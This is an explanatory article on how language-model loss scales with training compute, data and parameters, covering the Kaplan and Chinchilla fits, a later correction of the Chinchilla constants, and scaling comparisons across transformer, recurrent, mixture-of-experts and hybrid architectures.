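# How predictably AI capability grows with compute across different architectures

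## Compute, data, memory and loss

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training automatically adjusts these numbers step by step until the program does well on a large collection of examples. The large language models behind ChatGPT or Claude are trained mainly to guess the next piece of a text. Since about 2017, researchers have found that the error in those guesses falls along a smooth curve as the network, its training text and the computation used to train it grow. A formula fitted to such a curve is called a scaling law. Laboratories use scaling laws to plan expensive training runs, and forecasters use them to argue about how fast AI will improve.

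Most of the well-known curves come from one family of networks. Whether they are any guide to other families depends on architecture, meaning a network's design (how its units connect and how information passes through them) as distinct from its size or training data.

### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and their count, N, is the usual measure of a model's size, though conventions for counting them vary a little. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) excludes the embedding parameters, which turn each vocabulary item and its position into a list of numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them.

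Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text using a fixed vocabulary, which had 50,257 entries in the 2020 work. The letter D stands for the amount of data, but it has two meanings. Kaplan and colleagues used it for the size of the text collection. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) uses it for the number of tokens the model processes during training, so a document processed twice counts twice. The two figures agree as long as training doesn't repeat any text.

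Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. (FLOP per second, a measure of how fast a chip runs, is a different quantity with a confusingly similar name.) For a standard language model there is a handy estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. The forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which is two operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, adding four more. The estimate leaves out some computation that grows with the length of text the model handles at once, which Kaplan and colleagues judged to be small for the models they studied.

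In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Older papers would give that as roughly 6,800 petaFLOP-days, where one petaFLOP-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Some strong models take less compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported.

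Outsiders often have to estimate C another way, by multiplying the number of chip-days by the chip's peak speed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute treats both methods as valid but the formula as more precise. The brief also leaves out recomputation, in which developers calculate some intermediate values twice to save memory on the chip.

A model's training compute also depends on which stages of training are counted. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict a large body of text. Post-training follows and consists largely of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks and for good behaviour. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written jointly with policy staff at Google DeepMind, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when EU legislators drafted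 the AI Act. Post-training can now take a significant amount as well. The classic scaling laws relate loss to pretraining compute alone.

### Loss, and the part nobody can remove

For every token in a text, a language model gives a probability to each entry in its vocabulary. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half costs 0.69, a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6, and certainty in the right answer costs nothing. The model's loss is the average over many tokens:

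L = −(1/T) × Σ ln pₜ

where T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability given to the correct token at position t. Researchers measure it on held-out text, which they have kept out of the training data, so that a model cannot score well by having memorised the answers.

The loss L is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model with a loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of 2, so on average it is about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Loss also measures compression, since a good predictor can give short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes loss as a measure of a raw pretrained model's ability to compress the information in text. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer,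 adds that the measure does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage.

A loss figure is hard to interpret without knowing the test text and the tokenizer. If a tokenizer cuts text into longer pieces, the model makes fewer, harder predictions, so the loss per token rises even though the model predicts the text just as well. Laboratories also test on different text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published in November 2026, reports losses on the company's internal code, and Pachocki concedes that comparison across developers is difficult.

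No model will reach a loss of zero, because text is not fully predictable. After the words "the coin landed on", an ideal predictor would give heads and tails a probability of one half each, so its loss would be 0.69 whichever word came next. The average of this unavoidable loss over all text is the irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues describe it as the loss of an ideal generative process, which should equal the entropy of natural text. The rest of the total loss is the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can shrink.

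Nobody knows the irreducible loss of any large body of text. Pachocki says this is true of OpenAI's data. Researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to the losses of several models and finding the level at which the curve would flatten out, but this fitted floor may be higher than the true one. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) points out that a floor can include both noise in the data and structure that a given system could never represent at any size. A floor estimated from one architecture may therefore partly reflect the limits of that architecture, and another design might get below it.

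### The power law in one variable

The simplest scaling law has the same form in Zhao and Ren and in the textbook-style treatment of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026):

L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the floor, a sets the height of the curve, and α is the scaling exponent. Subtracting L∞ from both sides and taking logarithms gives log(L − L∞) = log a − α log C. This is a straight line with slope −α, which is why researchers plot these results on logarithmic axes.

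Suppose α is 0.1. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.1), or 0.794, and so removes about 21% of it. The next tenfold increase removes 21% of what is left. To halve the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, which is 2¹⁰, or 1,024 times. Small differences in the exponent matter enormously:

| Scaling exponent α | Reducible loss removed by 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
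|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |
| 0.1 | 21% | about 1,000 times |
| 0.2 | 37% | 32 times |

The proportional drop in total loss is smaller still. If a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.5 is floor, and α is 0.1, ten times the compute takes the reducible part from 0.50 to 0.40 and the total from 2.0 to 1.9, a drop of 5%. Fitting a power law to those two totals without accounting for the floor would give an exponent of about 0.023 instead of 0.1. Exponents from different papers are therefore not always directly comparable. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their 2020 law to the total loss with no floor term and got an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, which needs converting before it can be compared with an exponent for reducible loss.

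C can also stand for model size or amount of data in the same formula for loss, provided the experimenter either holds the other quantities fixed or sets them to their best values. Hoffmann and colleagues use a version with two variables, in which one term shrinks as parameters increase and another shrinks as training tokens increase. A run is compute-optimal when it divides a fixed amount of compute between model size and data so that loss is as low as possible.

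The formula describes measurements over a limited range and is not guaranteed to hold outside it. With too little data the error stays on a plateau, and near the floor the curve flattens again. Zhao and Ren state that an exponent describes a particular family of models over the fitted interval, and that a new distribution of text or a new training procedure can change both the slope and the floor.

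### Four architectures

The transformer is the dominant design for language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a network built solely on attention, an operation that relates each token directly to other tokens. In a language model, these are the earlier tokens, at any distance up to a maximum length.

A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size state at each step. It can use earlier text only through what that state retains. The LSTM is the classic example, and Mamba, a state-space model, is a recent one. In the older designs, each step has to wait for the one before, which *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) gives as the reason they are slow to train.

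A mixture-of-experts model stores many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, therefore count total and active parameters separately. Training compute scales with the active count.

A looped model applies the same block of layers several times before it produces an answer. Each extra pass adds computation but no new parameters, so *Parcae* (2026) treats looping as a way of scaling compute separate from the usual ones. Papers on looped models call this repetition "recurrence", which can be confused with the recurrence in recurrent networks. A looped model repeats layers at the same position in the text, while a recurrent network repeats its update from one token to the next.

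Because of these differences, training compute no longer follows simply from model size. Three models illustrate this, each trained on a trillion tokens with 10 billion parameters active in a single pass. A plain transformer stores those 10 billion and takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. A mixture of experts might store 80 billion and use 10 billion of them per token, for the same compute. A looped model might store 10 billion and run 8 billion of them four times. Its unrolled size, in the accounting of Chen and colleagues, is 10 + 3 × 8, or 34 billion, and training takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than three times as much. The question of how "bigger" models perform is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether bigger means more stored parameters or more arithmetic.

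### Two kinds of memory

Memory here refers to both the stored parameters and the working state. The parameters hold what the model learned in training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. The working state holds information about the text the model is reading.

Architectures differ in how much working memory they need and how many parameters they store. A transformer usually keeps intermediate results for every earlier token, so its working state grows with the length of the text. A recurrent network's state stays the same size however long the text is, so the network must discard or compress more as the text goes on. Mixtures of experts add stored parameters with little extra compute, and looped models add compute without adding stored parameters.

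### What "predictable" can mean

The statement that AI progress is predictable can mean any of four claims. The following sections cover them in turn, and the conclusions differ.

The weakest claim is that a curve fits the models already trained. A formula with three free constants can match a handful of points even if it is wrong, so a close fit is only modest evidence for it.

Extrapolation is more demanding because the curve has to predict the loss of a larger model of the same design before anyone trains it. Developers rely on extrapolation when they fit a law to cheap pilot runs and then commit a large budget. Errors grow as the forecast moves further beyond the pilot runs. If two fitted curves with exponents of 0.10 and 0.11 agree at the largest pilot run, their forecasts of reducible loss differ by about 2% at ten times that run's compute and by about 7% at a thousand times.

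A scaling law might also carry over to another architecture, in a strong form where the exponent stays the same and only the constant changes. If the exponents differ, the architecture that performs better at small scale might perform worse at large scale.

Loss is an average over every token, most of them routine, so it is not obvious how it translates into abilities such as writing working software or proving a theorem. Pachocki, who proposes loss as a shared measure for the industry, writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" which capabilities would arrive at which level. OpenAI's recent models have losses below 0.8 on the company's own code. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

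## How well a loss curve can be extrapolated

*Scaling laws literature review* (Villalobos, 2023) traces the modern study of scaling laws for deep learning to Joel Hestness and colleagues, who reported in 2017 that test loss fell as a power of the amount of training data in several domains. Earlier theory had suggested exponents of 1 or 1/2, but the measured ones were usually smaller than 1/2. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues fitted transformers and found that total loss scaled with exponents of 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues studied more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. Those models are long obsolete, but the formula from that study is still the most widely used, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026).

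### Splitting a compute budget

The formula gives loss as a function of model size N and training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor on the loss, A/N^α is the penalty for too small a model, and B/D^β is the penalty for too few training tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

A developer with a fixed budget C can't enlarge both N and D, because C ≈ 6ND. Replacing D with C/(6N) leaves one unknown:

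L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger model lowers the middle term and raises the last one. The lowest loss lies where the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that condition through by N gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, making the model 1% larger saves exactly as much loss as the matching 1% cut in tokens costs. Solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

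The token count D grows as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, model size and data should both grow as C^(1/2). Along the best path, both penalties shrink as C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β), so the two-variable formula reduces to a simple power law in compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, C/6 is 9.8 × 10²². The ratio αA/βB is 1.20, so G is 1.34, and the exponent on C/6 is 0.45. Under this fit, the best model for that budget has about 32 billion parameters and trains on 3.0 trillion tokens, or 93 tokens per parameter. Its predicted loss is 1.93, of which 0.24 is reducible. Chinchilla actually has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Two years later, a replication traced most of that mismatch to mistakes in the fit.

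The same constants give γ = 0.154, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the published exponents and finds that nearly all studies that fit the loss curve without a floor get an exponent of about 0.05, as Kaplan's team did.

### Forecasts made before the run

The best-known test of extrapolation is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, the company used this fit to predict the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code. The actual final loss fell on the fitted curve.

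That is a long way to extrapolate, and it worked partly because of how OpenAI prepared. A run of that size is too expensive to tune on its own, so the company had spent much of the project building training methods that behave the same way at every scale. The result is also a single run, plotted with no figure for the prediction error, and OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor the details of its architecture.

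A more transparent test comes from particle physics. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the 2022 formula to 136 combinations of compute budget and model size, none above 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. It used the best run for each combination from several learning rates and random seeds. The fit then predicted the loss of five later models, the largest of which used 113 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The largest error was 0.66% and the average was 0.26%.

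Even errors below 1% can matter, because most of the total loss is a floor that more compute can't reduce. With the constants above, an error of 1% in Chinchilla's loss is about 0.02, or 8% of the reducible part. Reducing the loss by that much would take roughly 1.7 times the compute. A forecast can therefore be accurate enough to catch a broken training run but too imprecise to show which of two slightly different recipes is better.

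### Two laws with different advice

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, and the amount of training data only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times as large and train on 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers broadly followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens. For Chinchilla's training compute, the rule gives a model of more than 800 billion parameters.

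Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and training tokens should each grow by a little over three times for each tenfold increase in compute. They tested this rule against the older one from Kaplan and colleagues at 10²¹ FLOP, where the best model size was about 2.9 billion parameters under their rule and 4.7 billion under the older one. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one did better. Their larger model, Chinchilla, then got a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large public text collection, with a quarter of the parameters and about the same compute.

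They attributed the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, but the 2020 experiments had used the same schedule for runs of every length. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs, first reproducing the 2020 procedure and then correcting it one step at a time. Kaplan's team had measured an exponent of 0.88 for how the best model size grows with compute, which fell to 0.73 after they adjusted for batch size.

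| Procedure | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 set-up | 0.835 |
| Counting the output layer's computation | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 |
| Also fitting the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning batch size, learning rate and optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 |

Correcting the decay schedule changed the exponent by only 0.03. The other three corrections accounted for most of the change, and each fixed an error that was worst for small models. The output layer, which turns the network's final state into probabilities over the vocabulary, accounts for about 10% of the computation in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest, so leaving it out made small models appear to use less computation than they did. The warm-up, a gradual rise of the learning rate at the start, lasted 1.57 billion tokens whatever the model's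 size, so some small models finished training before it ended. The batch, the amount of text behind each update, was so large that a small run got only a few hundred updates.

On logarithmic axes, an error that multiplies every measurement by the same factor only raises or lowers a line. An error that shrinks with scale changes the line's slope, so an extrapolation becomes less accurate the further it goes. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* by deliberately distorting the parameter counts behind the 2022 law. Multiplying all the counts by a constant left α almost unchanged. Adding or subtracting a constant, as happens when researchers disagree about whether to count embeddings, moved α between 0.20 and 0.48 and the loss floor between 1.57 and 1.90.

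Loss curves can be extrapolated more reliably when the small runs are carefully tuned, which takes more work than most teams put in. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. When they tried 4 hyperparameter settings at each scale, no law was visible. The law became clear at 64 settings and accurate only at 256. Larger models were easier to tune, with 28.1% of random settings coming close to the best loss at 134 million parameters, compared with 7.9% at 4 million. Even with good tuning, small errors compound when the curve is extended far beyond the fitted range, and the team recommends small experiments more for comparing designs than for forecasting an exact loss.

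Porian and colleagues also found that a power law with a floor extrapolated well after tuning. A 901-million-parameter model trained on a larger budget fell on the trend. Their untuned curves extrapolated poorly, so a smooth curve through badly tuned small models is weak evidence about large ones.

### The mistake in the 2022 constants

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) couldn't get the original measurements, so they recovered 240 usable runs from the coloured dots of a published chart. The published constants fitted these runs badly, and the researchers later found two reasons. β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 10¹¹ tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit, as the original team confirmed.

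The early stop also explained why the published uncertainty ranges were so narrow. Ranges that tight would have needed about 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500.

The first three rows of the table below are fitted constants, and the rest follow from the equations for the best split at Chinchilla's compute budget.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues |
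|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| α (parameters) | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β (data) | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best model size | 41 billion | 73 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 59 | 18 |
| Exponent γ for compute | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Predicted loss | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The corrected fit agrees with the model DeepMind built and with the two other methods the 2022 team had used to find the best split. The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up since. Schaeffer and colleagues found three possible interpretations of the original parameter counts, up to 15.2% apart, and each gave a ratio of about 20.

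The forecasts are less reliable. The two fits describe nearly the same runs and differ by only 3% in predicted loss at Chinchilla's scale. But at about 50 times that compute, which the largest training runs have since far exceeded, the first fit predicts a loss below the second fit's floor. At least one of them must be wrong there, and the 2022 runs weren't enough to determine which. Zhao and Ren explain that, in general, a fitted floor, amplitude and slope are coupled, so uncertainty about the floor adds to uncertainty about the other two.

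The best split between parameters and training tokens is uncertain too. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the corrected fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, or a best model of 2 to 0.6 trillion parameters. However, loss changes slowly around the best split. Under the corrected constants, a model of Gopher's size trained with Chinchilla's compute would have a loss only 0.02 higher than the best model, though nearly doubling compute would lower the loss by only about the same amount. This slow change also helps explain how the 2020 law could describe loss so smoothly and still be so wrong about the best model size.

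### Where the exponent might come from

Hoffmann and colleagues had theoretical reasons to expect exponents near 1/2, because mathematicians have proved rates of that kind for two-layer networks and for simple step-by-step optimization. The measured values were well below that. There are two families of explanation for the lower exponents, and both start from the data.

One theory attributes the slope of the loss curve to the dimension of the data. A piece of data may consist of thousands of numbers but vary in only a few independent directions, as photographs of one face vary mainly with angle, light and expression. Suppose the data have d such directions, and a network with N parameters approximates the right answer with about N flat patches covering the space. The width of each patch then shrinks as N^(−1/d). If the true answer varies smoothly, the error within a patch grows as the square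 of its width, and the squared error as the fourth power, so loss falls as N^(−4/d). Halving the width of the patches takes 2^d times as many of them, which is why high-dimensional data give shallow curves. Villalobos judged the work of Sharma and Kaplan (2020) and Bahri and colleagues (2021) the most convincing theory he had found. Both papers showed, mathematically and experimentally, that the exponent is inversely proportional to the dimension.

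The theory is hard to check for language. An exponent of 0.34, from a fit with a floor, would imply a dimension of about 12, while Kaplan's 0.076, from a fit without one, would imply about 53. Without an independent measurement of the dimension of text, either exponent is consistent with the theory.

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, the quantization model of neural scaling. In this model, predicting text requires a very large number of separate skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. Some skills are useful all the time, but most are useful very rarely, and the network learns them in order of usefulness. If the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+α)), then after the network has learned the first n skills, the remaining loss is the sum of the other skills' frequencies, which is proportional to n^(−α). If the number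 of skills learned grows in proportion to the number of parameters N, loss follows a power law in N with exponent α. The loss curve is smooth even though the network learns each skill abruptly, because the loss averages over so many skills.

Architecture has little effect on the slope in either theory. Under the dimension theory, a design that uses its parameters more efficiently has more patches for the same N, which lowers A without changing α. Architecture does change α if the design can't find the low-dimensional structure, because d is then the much larger dimension of the raw input, or if its patches can bend, which changes the 4 in 4/d. Under the skills theory, designs have the same slope if they learn the same skills in the same order and need a similar number of parameters per skill. A recurrent network whose fixed-size state could never support some skill would have a higher floor.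 A design that needs more parameters for rare skills than for common ones would have a shallower slope. Clear differences in slope between well-tuned architectures would therefore be evidence against the simplest version of both theories.

No one can yet derive the constants for a transformer trained on real text from theory. Porian and colleagues cite two derivations showing that model size should grow as the square root of compute, one for a form of linear regression and one for data generated by infinitely wide two-layer networks. Neither setting includes attention or language. They also cite an experiment with plain multilayer networks trained on images, in which the exponent was 0.35 instead of 0.5, so the square-root relationship is unlikely to be universal.

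Recent work has done more to improve the fit of scaling laws than to explain them. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) uses eight constants, which a developer has to refit for each new design, dataset or training recipe. Lourie and colleagues tried several simple models of how the best training settings change with scale, and none worked consistently. The optimizer's effect is especially poorly explained. The dimension and skills arguments describe what a network could represent or learn, but they give little guidance on how the learning rate or batch size should affect the slope. The Kaplan dispute showed that those settings can change the measured slope substantially.

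### Running short of text

The best split of compute between parameters and training tokens requires a lot of data. At 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens needed grows as the square root of compute, and a pretraining run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need a model of 2 trillion parameters and about 41 trillion tokens. Bryant and Liu note that frontier developers have begun to reuse text as the supply of scraped text runs out. Chinchilla had already trained on its Wikipedia text 3.4 times and its main web collection 1.24 times.

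*How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) summarizes the standard result, from Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023, that training stays stable for up to about four passes over the same data and that the benefit of further passes falls to nothing after about sixteen.

The 2022 formula can't represent this because it doesn't distinguish new tokens from repeated ones. It also implies that a larger model always has a lower loss for the same data, but a model with far more parameters than examples can start to memorize them and do worse on new text. The loss it predicts also rises to infinity as the amount of data approaches zero, although a model that has learned nothing has a finite loss of about 10.8 with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

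Bryant and Liu replace it with

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^μ/D^ν

Here L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, T is the number of tokens seen, counting repeats, and D is the number of different tokens. The third part of h, which is new, grows with model size and shrinks only with fresh data. For any fixed dataset, results therefore get worse beyond a certain model size, however much compute the developer uses. In experiments with 60,000 images of handwritten digits, this happened at about 250,000 parameters. When h is small and each token appears once, the formula behaves like the old one.

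They tested both formulas by hiding the tenth of runs that used the most compute and predicting their losses. On two large sets of language-model runs without repeated data, including the original 2022 data, the old formula was off by about 2%. Its error was about 9% on Muennighoff's data, which includes repetition, and between 16% and 33% on their own small experiments with repeated data. A second set of tests hid the runs with the most data. Across both sets of tests, the new formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 cases, and the best rival's error was typically 1.5 times as large. Some of that advantage comes from the new formula's extra constants, but extra constants don't usually help with runs outside the fitted range.

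Other recent laws also cover the quality of the data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) accounts for repeated and paraphrased text in one law. Fitted to models of 14 and 30 million parameters, the law predicted the loss of models with 60 to 600 million, some of them trained for 64 passes over the data, with an error of about 8%. That is respectable for a twentyfold extrapolation in size, but far too imprecise for planning a frontier run. *InfoLaw* (2026), which weights text by quality and discounts repeats, had an average error of 0.15% and a worst case of 0.96% on mixtures and model sizes outside the fit, up to 7 billion parameters.

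Choosing better data may change the curve itself. Villalobos cites a 2022 study by Ben Sorscher and colleagues in which pruning less useful examples made loss fall exponentially with dataset size for some tasks, instead of as a power law. He also cites Ethan Caballero and colleagues, who found that breaks in a scaling trend are hard to predict from smaller runs. A developer who switches from fresh web text to repeated, filtered or paraphrased text partway through scaling up is in effect starting a new curve, and needs new pilot runs to fit it.

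## Whether architectures differ in slope or only by a constant factor

Changing the architecture produces a new scaling curve, just as changing the training text does. Developers choose between designs by comparing small models, because training every candidate at full size would cost too much. These comparisons are reliable only if the curves have the same exponent, so that they stay a constant factor apart as compute grows.

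### What a steeper slope is worth

Suppose an old design (1) and a new design (2) both follow L = E + a × C^(−α), with the same floor E but their own values of a and α. The compute multiplier of the new design is the compute the old one needs, divided by the compute the new one needs, to reach the same loss. If r is the reducible loss, L − E, the law gives C = (a/r)^(1/α), and so

M(r) = (a₁/r)^(1/α₁) ÷ (a₂/r)^(1/α₂)

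If the exponents are equal, r cancels out and M = (a₁/a₂)^(1/α), which is the same at every scale. On logarithmic axes, the new curve is the old one shifted sideways. The shift can be large even when the losses are close. With α = 0.1, a 10% lower coefficient means the new design needs (1/0.9)^10 ≈ 2.9 times less compute to reach the same loss.

If the exponents differ, r stays in the formula. Suppose the old design has an exponent of 0.10 and the new one 0.12. Halving the reducible loss takes 1,024 times the compute with the old design, as before, and 2^8.33, or about 323 times, with the new one. If both start at the same loss with the same compute, the new design needs 3.2 times less compute after one halving and 10 times less after two. This gain is scale-dependent, meaning its multiplier changes with the amount of compute.

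The old design needs about 1,000 times as much compute to halve its reducible loss, so the gap opens slowly. The multiplier grows in proportion to C₁^(1 − α₁/α₂), where C₁ is the old design's compute. The exponent here is 1/6, so each tenfold increase in C₁ raises the multiplier by a factor of about 1.47. If the new design initially needed three times as much compute as the old one, it would catch up only once the old design's compute had grown by a factor of 3^6, or 729. A laboratory that compared the two at the starting scale would choose the old design, even though the new one is better beyond that point.

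### Ten architectures at Google

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google (2023) ran an early broad test in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. They trained more than 100 models of ten architectures, ranging from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, to fill in missing stretches of text. Every model saw the same amount of text, and the team then trained each one further on a set of language-understanding tests. They fitted a straight line to the results for each architecture, where a higher slope means that extra compute helped more.

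| Architecture | What it changes | Slope for pretraining loss | Slope for test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| GLU-Transformer | Gated feed-forward layers | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Evolved Transformer | Layout found by automated search | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| MLP-Mixer | Simple mixing of positions instead of attention over the input | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Performer | Cheaper approximation of attention | 0.25 | 0.05 |
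| ALBERT | One set of weights shared by all layers | 0.08 | −0.12 |

The plain transformer had the best slope for loss, although other designs beat it at particular sizes. The Performer scaled poorly. Moving from the "base" size to the "large" size, which uses about three times the compute, reduced its loss from 2.23 to 2.16, while the same step reduced the transformer's loss from 1.75 to 1.61.

Scores on the tests often didn't follow pretraining loss. Three of the models ended pretraining with the same loss, 1.61, but scored differently on SuperGLUE, a collection of reading and reasoning tests. The large transformer scored 78.3, the largest Funnel Transformer, which shortens its input from layer to layer, scored 68.0, and the largest MLP-Mixer scored 58.9. Tay and colleagues suggest that these tests require relating separate parts of the input to each other, which some designs without full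 attention do badly. Two architectures with identical loss curves could therefore still perform differently on particular tasks.

Their slopes differ from the scaling exponents in the formula above because the fits have no floor and the amount of text was fixed. They describe what happens as the model grows, not as the total compute budget grows with the best split between parameters and tokens. The models were also scaled up unevenly. The Switch Transformer, an early mixture of experts, improved up to 3.9 billion parameters, but its loss then rose from 1.56 to 1.62 at 29.6 billion. The team says that it scaled that last model poorly and that readers should discount it. Including it still lowers the fitted slope to 0.23, so one badly trained model at the end of a range can make a design look as though it doesn't scale.

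### Recurrent and hybrid models with nearly parallel curves

Later comparisons mostly involved recurrent designs that had already become competitive. In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao compared their Mamba architecture with transformers at sizes up to about 1.3 billion parameters and found that it matched a strong modern transformer recipe. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024), Michael Poli and colleagues trained more than 500 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Their best hybrids, which combined several kinds of layer, reached a lower loss than transformers or Mamba for the same compute.

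Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, give figures at two sizes, with every model trained on 60 billion tokens:

| | Loss at 350 million parameters | Loss at 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.882 | 2.750 |
| Mamba | 2.880 | 2.758 |
| Hybrid, half of each | 2.850 | 2.725 |

Mamba is slightly ahead at the smaller size and slightly behind at the larger one. A shallower slope would produce this pattern, but the gaps of 0.002 and 0.008 are small enough to be noise. The hybrid's lead is steadier. Assuming an irreducible loss of about 1.8, its reducible loss is 3.0% lower than the transformer's at the smaller size and 2.6% lower at the larger one, which is close to a constant factor. However, two sizes at a single token count are not enough to determine the exponent.

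Bae and colleagues describe the hybrids' "compute-optimal scaling slope" as lying between those of the transformer and Mamba. That slope concerns how to divide a compute budget between model size and training text, not how fast loss falls. Mamba did best with larger models and less text, transformers with about 20 tokens per parameter, and hybrids fell in between. Their largest models had 3 billion parameters, and they note that pure Mamba models often show diminishing returns at larger scale.

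The largest of these comparisons is between the transformer and xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM whose state updates allow it to process stretches of text in parallel during training. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The xLSTMs reached a lower loss at every compute budget, and the curves were nearly parallel. At 22 tokens per parameter, the exponents were 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM. At higher ratios, up to 1,100 tokens per parameter, they stayed between 0.046 and 0.049.

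These particular fits have no floor, and that alone could make the transformer's slope 6% steeper even if both designs have the same true exponent. If the difference is real, the transformer would eventually catch up. The slope of the total loss equals the true exponent times the share of the loss that is still reducible. Suppose both designs have a true exponent of 0.2 and a floor of 1.8, and at some budget the transformer has a loss of 2.40 and xLSTM 2.35. The measured slopes would then be 0.2 × 0.60/2.40 = 0.050 for the transformer and 0.2 × 0.55/2.35 = 0.047 for xLSTM. The better design has the shallower slope only because a smaller share of its loss is reducible.

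The gap between these two designs also depends on the length of text they process at once. The compute used by attention grows with the square of that length, while the compute used by xLSTM grows in proportion to it. Beck and colleagues therefore counted operations exactly, instead of using the 6ND estimate, and repeated some of the experiments at 2,048 and 16,384 tokens. As the text got longer, the best transformer for a fixed amount of compute became much smaller, while the best xLSTM hardly changed. A developer who lengthens the context while scaling up would see xLSTM's advantage grow with compute, even if the two designs had the same exponent at any one length.

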